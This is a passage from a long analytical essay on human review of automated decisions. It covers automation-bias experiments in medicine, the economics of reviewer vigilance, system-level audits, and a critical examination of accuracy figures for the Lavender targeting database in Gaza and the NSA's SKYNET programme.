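Huq's argument is less conclusive when a decision depends on facts that the system never received. Suppose a well-calibrated system gives 100 people a 20 percent risk of reoffending. The 80 who will not reoffend get the same score as the 20 who will, and calibration gives none of the 80 a way to show that they are different. Huq can answer that a human judge would often be just as uncertain, which is true. But sometimes one of the 80 knows something decisive, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and an appeal requires the person claiming such an exception to provide the evidence.

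### Human error and hurried officials

The harder objection is that more civilians would die if soldiers made the decisions. With the error rates above, soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 30 of every 1,000 strikes, and the improved weapon does so in 10. Anyone who insists on soldiers accepts 20 more such strikes in every 1,000 for the sake of a principle. If the civilians could choose beforehand, and cared only about surviving, they would choose the machine.

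Heyns had one reply that does not depend on dignity. Robots make war easier to wage for the side that owns them, so governments may fight more. If the number of strikes triples, the better weapon also wrongly hits civilians 30 times, but an error rate per strike does not measure that increase. This reply rests on a prediction, which could be wrong. The reply from principle is that some acts are wrong even when they reduce the total harm, which is why most people would not let a surgeon kill one patient to save five with the organs. The two sides disagree about whether delegating a killing is one of those acts, and an error rate cannot resolve that disagreement.

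In practice, human deciders often fall far short of what the principle promises. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care. Press reports also described officers spending about 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, an Israeli military system. It is unclear how such brief reviews protect the dignity of the people affected.

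A defender can say that a sham hearing is no argument against hearings, and that a right to a human decision must include enough time, information and authority to decide differently. This is a fair answer, but such reviews take far longer. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they take 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly 150 doctors for those two months. No insurer or government will pay for that much review of every decision, so anyone who takes the principle seriously has to choose which decisions receive it.

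### Which decisions the arguments cover

The argument from dignity applies to the fewest decisions, namely deliberate killing and perhaps criminal punishment, but it has the strictest requirement, which is that a person decide before anything happens. The Red Cross is mainly concerned with weapons aimed at people, and the argument has little force against a system that shoots down incoming missiles. It also doesn't apply to software that correctly renews a blood pressure prescription, since that doesn't treat the patient as an object.

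Responsibility matters for every serious decision, but a named person can often take it for the whole system, provided they can foresee its failures and have the power to stop it. The right to contest fits decisions that apply a rule or standard to somebody, such as refusing a benefit or a loan, dismissing a teacher or taking down a post. Review on appeal is usually enough if the reviewer has time to think, but it cannot help someone a weapon has already killed.

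Reading a scan is different because whether a shadow is a tumour is a question of fact, and the patient mostly wants the right answer soon. The patient may still want a doctor to explain the result and discuss what to do about it. But the case for having a doctor check the reading rests almost entirely on reliability, so good enough accuracy figures could justify removing that check.

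## The case for overseeing the system instead of each decision

A right to a human decision is worth little if the human only confirms what a machine has already decided. Many researchers who study reviewers think this usually happens, and that it becomes more likely as systems improve. They favour overseeing the system as a whole, because they think someone who approves outputs one at a time catches few mistakes and mainly protects the organisation.

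Ben Green made this case about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and some ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that people cannot do the oversight these policies assign them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty software, because an agency can answer complaints by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision.

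The claim that oversight rules encourage bad purchases is hard to test because nobody knows what an agency would have bought without the rule. There is far more evidence about whether people can provide the oversight these rules require.

### Why watching a machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty long before modern AI in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than the operator does, then ask the operator to check the computer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Even that requires the same judgment that the engineers thought inadequate for the original task.

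Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose skills they no longer use, yet the machine hands them control when something has gone wrong and they need unusual skill.

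Bainbridge's operators watched a continuous process, whereas a benefits officer or a radiologist gets separate cases and can stop to read the file. Checking can also be much easier than doing. An accountant may see that a tax bill is absurd without redoing the return, and a reviewer may have information that the computer lacks, like the observer who knew about the professor's broken leg. So reviewing each decision is sometimes possible, but only if the reviewer has time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who oversee such algorithms are "on a tight schedule".

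### Who takes the blame

When a reviewer fails to stop a mistake, people tend to blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to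 correct the angle, the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. The autopilot had not malfunctioned under the certification rules, which require only that it give the pilots a specified time to take over. Elish suggests that regulators should certify the machine and its operators together.

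Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misclassified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were off because Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors later decided Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had apparently been streaming a television show and was partly to blame. But a company that pays someone to sit for hours in a car that drives itself should expect lapses of attention.

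Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the patients sued the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her argument is about what a human operator adds to such a system, and an operator who cannot prevent a failure adds very little accountability.

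### Experiments on automation bias

Medical researchers have measured automation bias by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

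| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The exact figures may not carry over to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and made many more mistakes than a hospital would tolerate.

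The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), all in Pakistan, were better prepared. They had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors account for the whole gap, the difference on the three affected cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

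This trial had no group working without AI, so it could not show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Other studies suggest it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) tested people reading X-rays before and after they saw AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. Among students, wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6.

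On those averages, the feedback helps overall if it is right more than about a quarter of the time, which is good for a doctor who wants assistance. But an organisation employs a reviewer for the cases where the system is wrong, and in those cases people did worse after seeing its answer.

However, agreement with a wrong answer is not always automation bias, because doctors may make the same mistake without the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study in which 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the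 same mistake 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the three researchers works for the tool's maker, so the benefit should be treated with some caution.

The 38.8 percent figure suggests that doctors and machines make mistakes on the same hard cases. Warning reviewers not to trust the machine would not prevent mistakes they would have made anyway.

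### When reviewers resist

Better design can reduce automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The remedy depends on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors, and they may be prone to some of the same errors.

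Experts can also ignore a model's score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. More than 70 percent of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking depending on the model, yet a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

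This is good evidence that people do not always defer, but it doesn't show that they catch errors, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues cite better evidence of people catching errors at a child welfare hotline, where workers were less likely to follow the system when its displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But freedom to overrule can also make decisions worse. In a Kentucky bail study they cite, judges departed from the recommended default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

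The admissions officers read essays and recommendation letters and made the decision themselves, using the score as one piece of evidence. A reviewer who is shown the system's answer and asked to approve it is in a very different position. An organisation could have reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the system's, which should make them harder to sway. But this would take about as long as deciding the case without a system, and would remove most of the savings that led the organisation to automate.

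### Errors that become rare

Even a reviewer who does not trust the machine can miss mistakes because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up too soon because they had learned that there was usually nothing to find.

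Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a breast clinic, where cancer is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) reports that radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, compared with 12 percent when radiologists read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer.

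Improving a system makes its errors rarer, so reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them. If the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.5 percent, one case in 200 contains an error instead of one in 10. Nobody has measured exactly how far reviewers' catch rate would fall, and looking for a flaw in a written decision differs from looking for a lump. But it would be surprising if the effect vanished, since a reviewer who has approved 199 correct outputs in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

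### Human and machine together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, a human and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision. If reviewers had caught enough mistakes, the combination would have done better than either alone.

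When people outperformed the AI, combining the two usually gave better results than people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. This fits the experiments on automation bias, because people need some skill at the task to know when to overrule the AI.

These findings support the case for dropping review once a system beats its reviewers. But people and AI together still did better than people alone, and the experiments tested only the ways of combining them that the researchers chose. A hospital cannot learn from an average across 106 studies whether its own reviewers help. The studies also came out between 2020 and 2023, so they tested much weaker systems than today's. If the pattern holds, reviewers will find it harder to improve on the decisions of stronger systems.

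### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual control, which later generations would not have. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, suggests that such skills can fade within months. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after four Polish centres introduced it to highlight possible growths on the screen. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

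The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have caused the fall. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Other hospitals should still check whether the same thing is happening to them.

If the effect is real, it also distorts the comparison between machines and people. An AI system whose accuracy stays the same will seem to pull further ahead of doctors whose unaided performance is getting worse. A hospital could cite the growing gap as a reason to stop asking doctors to check the system's decisions.

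### The cost of keeping people alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the University of Pennsylvania, add an economic reason in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). They argue that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more a firm must pay to keep its human supervisor vigilant.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that checking a case carefully takes a reviewer effort worth $1, and that the company cannot tell whether the reviewer checked. The company pays a bonus for each case unless the decision turns out to be wrong. If the system errs in 10 percent of cases and careful checking catches 80 percent of the errors, skipping the check raises the reviewer's risk of losing the bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile. If the system errs in only 0.5 percent of cases, skipping the check raises the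 risk by 0.4 points, and the bonus must be at least $250. The company would have to pay it in nearly every case, because the decision is nearly always right.

Paying reviewers for each error they catch would be cheaper, since the company would rarely owe the money, but it would tempt them to overturn correct outputs. Another solution is to plant known errors. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage, then telling the screener that the weapon was a test. Planting errors keeps them from becoming too rare and lets the company measure how many the reviewer catches. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone makes it fail more often on purpose, but reviewers who learn immediately which errors were tests have less reason to lose trust.

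### A thousand cases

The following illustrative figures show how the reviewers' record changes when a system improves and its reviewers become less alert. In both columns, reviewers wrongly overturn 1 percent of the system's correct outputs.

| For every 1,000 cases | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 10% | 0.5% |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 5 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 50% |
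| Errors that reviewers fix | 80 | 2.5 |
| Errors that reviewers introduce | 9 | 10 |
| Total errors without review | 100 | 5 |
| Total errors with review | 29 | 12.5 |

Reviewers of the original system prevent a net 71 errors. Reviewers of the improved system fix two or three errors but introduce about 10, which more than doubles the total number of errors. The share of correct interventions falls from about 90 percent to about 20 percent. A manager who compares the log of the reviewers' decisions with later outcomes will conclude that they now do more harm than good, which is true by a simple count of errors.

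Falling vigilance only partly explains this net loss. If the reviewers still caught 80 percent of errors, they would fix four and introduce 10. At that catch rate, review reduces total errors when the system is wrong in more than about 1.2 percent of cases. At a 50 percent catch rate, the threshold is about 2 percent. Between those two error rates, review fails only because the reviewers have become less alert, and an organisation could make it work again by helping them concentrate.

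Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the system writes prescriptions, its five errors are dangerous overdoses, and a reviewer who wrongly overturns a prescription makes the patient wait an extra day. If one overdose does as much harm as 100 such delays, the reviewers prevent harm equal to 250 delays and cause 10 delays. Reviewing the improved system is worthwhile whenever an error that reviewers catch would do more than about four times the harm of one they introduce.

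This works only if the reviewers catch the severe errors. If they notice spelling mistakes and miss the overdoses, their work does little good even if they catch half of all errors. An organisation therefore needs to record the severity and direction of each error.

A log of reviewers' decisions also leaves out the errors that everyone missed. Naito (2026) makes this point in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about fields such as patent examination, where AI can flood reviewers with material. If an institution handles *V* outputs, a share *p* of them are wrong and reviewers detect a share *d* of the errors, the institution sees *V* × *p* × *d* errors and misses *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*). In the table, reviewers miss 20 of the original system's errors and 2.5 of the improved system's. But if the improved system is cheap enough that the organisation uses it for 8,000 cases instead of 1,000, reviewers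 again miss 20 errors.

Agreement figures are even less informative. Reviewers in the example accept about 91 percent of the original system's outputs and 99 percent of the improved system's. If they stopped reading and approved everything, agreement would reach 100 percent however often the system was wrong. An organisation whose reviewers spend 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim, or the reported 20 seconds on a target in Gaza, can expect high agreement. It might then cite this as evidence that the system no longer needs human review.

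### What would replace review

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify the whole arrangement before they adopt it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas most of the policies Green studied assumed that human oversight would work.

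Bainbridge's proposals deal with daily operation. Automatic alarms should monitor for rare faults, because people cannot. Systems should fail obviously, so that operators notice a growing problem before it is out of control. Operators should control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, since they get so little practice in ordinary work. Bainbridge thought nobody should build a process that can fail too fast for people to respond if there is no reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

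Gaube and colleagues describe how organisations can combine several layers of oversight. One person may correct single outputs in real time, while developers study results over days or weeks for declining performance or unfair treatment of a group, and redesign or retrain the system if necessary. Compliance officers check that the system meets legal and contractual requirements. A hospital with these layers could still have doctors review the riskiest cases, but it would not depend on them to discover that the system had got worse.

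Looking at many cases together can expose faults that someone reviewing one case at a time would have little chance of noticing. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting what each would cost. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). They found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

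### Whose figures the overseers use

People who oversee a whole system still need to know how often it is wrong, and that figure may be in dispute. If they rely on the developer's test cases and definition of an error, they will repeat the developer's mistakes. Green's public review does not solve this problem by itself, because voters can approve a misleading figure as easily as officials can.

Defenders of system-level oversight can reply that independent auditors don't have to use the developer's figures. Auditors can choose their own cases, including ones the system cleared, and have experts judge them without seeing its answer. They can also change the reference standard, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The algorithm they studied predicted costs well, and its fault became visible only when they compared its scores with how ill the patients were.

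Auditors can also run the same kind of test as the developer on new patients. Epic, which supplies hospital record systems, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and reported an area of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). At the threshold they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

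This reply works only if the auditors are independent. A developer that pays the auditor and chooses which records the auditor sees can shape the result. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works also applies to audits, and hardly anyone has tested whether audited systems cause less harm afterward.

Obermeyer and Wong also had hospital records that showed how ill the patients were. An auditor of military targeting may have no such source, because the army that chose the target may also control most of the evidence about who was there.

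## Military targeting: what a 90 percent figure permitted

The 90 percent accuracy figure for Lavender, an Israeli military database, came from inside the army that relied on it, and nobody outside has been able to check it. According to officers who used it, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, rests on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian published its own account, but +972 had shared the interviews with it (Fortune, 2024), so the two reports depend on the same witnesses.

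The officers said that the software learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and then searched for similar people. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. In earlier wars, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to assemble evidence about each one, which was possible with a list of a few dozen names. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target, whatever their rank, but it did not know who most of the junior members were.

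At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected, and found it right about 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. An officer the magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man, because the army assumed the military wings had no women. B. said he contributed nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". At its peak, the list held 37,000 people.

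If this account is right, the army still required a person to decide on each strike but removed almost everything that could have led that person to a different decision from the machine's.

The officers' accounts differ on timing. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If so, it was ending just as the approval arrived. Another said that the army began tracking everyone on the list some weeks later, around the time that ground troops entered Gaza. Nobody has reported how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so it is impossible to calculate how many people died because of errors on the list.

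### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. It also said commanders must weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians, and may not strike if that harm would be excessive. The military added that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and it "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

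A longer account by the IDF (2024), updated on 19 October 2026, describes three stages of human approval. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The military says Lavender can never be the only basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate" it is. In a statement carried by the NZ Herald, it also said its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but it gave no figures.

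The dispute resurfaced in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It features 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors explain that they had used some of these interviews in their earlier reports, so not all of the film's evidence is new. According to Screen Daily's review, the film says a "15% error rate" was acceptable, but the review does not explain what the percentage measures.

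The military replied on 1 October that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike in the IDF" (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*). It also denied that its directives had ever given automatic permission to endanger a fixed number of civilians, and said it had assessed the results of its strikes and reviewed hundreds of incidents. Its best point is that intelligence officers usually see only the early stages and may not know what the people who plan and approve strikes do later. B. had in fact said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage.

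Much of the army's denial describes what its rules require, so it and the officers' accounts could both be true: officers may have spent 20 seconds on an examination that was supposed to be independent. But the army's claim that it does not use AI to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to footage that +972 obtained. He also insisted, as the military does now, that people make the final decisions.

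The military and its critics therefore agree that a high accuracy figure does not justify skipping the analyst's review, but they disagree about whether the military followed this principle.

### What the sample measured

The checkers drew their sample from people Lavender had selected, so the 90 percent was a positive predictive value, meaning the share of selected people who were correctly identified. The sample already reflected how common militants were among people above the threshold, so the objection that even an accurate test flags mostly innocent people when true cases are rare does not apply.

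The sample was also big enough to give a reasonable estimate. If it contained 300 people, the standard error was

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 87 to 93 percent. If 10 percent of a list of 37,000 people were wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The sampling error alone puts the number between about 2,400 and 5,000. A larger sample would have narrowed this range, but an army willing to accept 3,700 mistakes would probably have accepted 5,000.

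The 90 percent figure depends on how the checkers decided who was a militant. +972 does not describe their method, but they presumably used the army's own intelligence. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son, an older brother or a stranger. A checker who looked only at such a phone's past contacts would find a militant's contacts and count the identification as correct, while one who listened to recent calls might notice that somebody else was speaking. If the checkers looked only at past contacts, the true figure was below 90 percent.

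"In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one officer said. A sample from the second or third week cannot show how well the software worked later, after more people had lost their phones or given them away.

### Looser thresholds and definitions

B. said that there was constant pressure from above to produce more targets, and that when the army ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold". People with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so each time the threshold dropped, it would have added a group with a higher error rate than the people already on the list.

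Suppose the checkers took their sample when the list had 20,000 names, of which 2,000 were wrong. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people, of whom 6,800, or 40 percent, are not militants. The list now has 8,800 wrong names and is 76 percent accurate, but anyone who relies on the old sample will still describe it as 90 percent accurate. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. The checkers could have estimated those with little effort by taking a fresh sample of a few hundred people just above each new threshold.

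B. also said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that Lavender then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, which would have made the software more likely to pick civilians with similar communication patterns.

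Whether the 90 percent figure is plausible depends heavily on who counts as a militant. If 90 percent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were militants, it had found roughly 33,300 of them. Israeli officials commonly estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 fighters before the war, and Islamic Jihad had some thousands more. By that count, the software would have found nearly every militant in Gaza while making few mistakes, which is hard to believe. But in 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Under that broader definition, Lavender would have found 70 percent of militants, which makes the 90 percent figure much more plausible.

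Even a correct identification does not settle whether the army may attack someone. +972 describes the sample in one place as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the errors as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed many civilians. Under the laws of war, as the IDF told the Guardian, a person is a lawful target if they belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities. A clerk in a Hamas ministry is affiliated with Hamas but meets neither condition.

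### The other people in the house

The officers said the army often attacked people on the list in their homes, usually at night. Some said it used unguided bombs on junior militants to save more expensive bombs. Two said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which the military denies.

An officer called A. gave the example of a house containing one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs ten such houses and everyone inside dies. If the identifications are 90 percent accurate, the strikes kill 9 militants and 101 civilians, but only one of those civilians counts as an error. With perfect identification, they would kill 10 militants and 100 civilians. The system's error rate would fall from 10 percent to zero, while civilian deaths would fall by 1 percent.

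Abraham told Screen Daily much the same thing about the 15 percent figure. The mistakes were not his main concern, because most of the civilians died in strikes that worked as planned. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Any such judgment has to rest heavily on the officers' testimony.

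The 90 percent figure also leaves out errors about where the target was. The officers said that bombs sometimes hit a house after the wanted man had left, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was still there. A strike could therefore kill his family but not him, even when Lavender had identified him correctly.

### Precision and the number of strikes

In the opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that precision became a reason to use more force. He writes that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, unintended deaths increased. By its own count, the army struck 15,000 targets in the first five weeks of the war, up to 10 November 2023. That was more than twice the number it had struck in the 51-day war of 2014.

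The number of wrong names depends on the length of the list as well as the error rate. The old lists named a few dozen senior commanders. If half the names on a list of 50 had been wrong, that would have been 25 people. A list of 37,000 with a 10 percent error rate has 3,700 wrong names, which is 148 times as many at a fifth of the error rate. Christof Heyns warned that robots could make governments fight more, and his warning applies here, although people still dropped these bombs.

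It is harder to know what the army would have done without the software. Ben Daniel recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets." A government with that attitude might have bombed on even less information. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, concludes that the evidence suggests the tools were meant for speed more than accuracy.

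B. defended the machine on different grounds, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. Ronald Arkin had also argued that robots would not kill for revenge, but he saw this as a reason to have them hold fire until the target was certain. According to B., officers used Lavender to find more people to attack when they ran short of targets.

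### Whether there was time to check

Another officer said that checking was worth an intelligence officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," he said. Under this approach, the targets who matter most to the army get the most careful review, but a mistaken bombing does the same harm to a family whether the army thought the father was a commander or a private.

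A 10 percent error rate is also high enough for ordinary review to reduce errors overall. Suppose careful reviewers remove half of the people who do not belong on the list and wrongly remove 3 percent of the real militants. On a list of 37,000, they would remove 1,850 innocent people and about 1,000 militants. Such reviewers prevent more errors than they cause whenever the system is wrong in more than about 5.7 percent of cases, even if bombing an innocent person and sparing a militant count as equally bad. A wrongly removed militant can be put back on the list when better evidence arrives.

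Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts on 12-hour shifts could finish in just over two weeks. If each case needed ten hours, the same analysts would need about ten months, and the officer's objection would be much stronger. The officers described the old process as lengthy but did not say how many hours it took. The army could still have checked as many people as it had time for and attacked only those, but it would then have had fewer targets, which was the problem Lavender was supposed to solve.

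### A low false-alarm rate in Pakistan

The US National Security Agency's (NSA) SKYNET programme shows what happens when people rely on an impressive figure without considering the base rate. SKYNET analysed phone records from Pakistan to find terrorists and their couriers. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) describes leaked slides from 2012 in which the NSA reported a false-positive rate of 0.008 percent in some tests and 0.18 percent in others. The system examined the records of about 55 million people. The people it flagged included Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report.

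These rates are shares of the innocent people, whereas Lavender's 10 percent was a share of the people on the list. Comparing the two systems also requires knowing how many true targets there were and how many SKYNET found. Best Practice AI's *Defense & National Security* gives 50 percent as the intended miss rate. The number of true targets is unknown, so the table below is based on an assumed 2,000 and Bayes' formula.

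| False-positive rate | True targets flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 1,000 | about 99,000 | 1% |
| 0.008% | 1,000 | about 4,400 | 19% |

Even at the lower rate, four out of five flags are wrong. For nine out of ten to be right, about 79,000 of the 55 million people would have to be terrorists or couriers. Patrick Ball, a data scientist quoted by ZME Science, said the software would also miss any terrorists who differed statistically from the ones used to train it.

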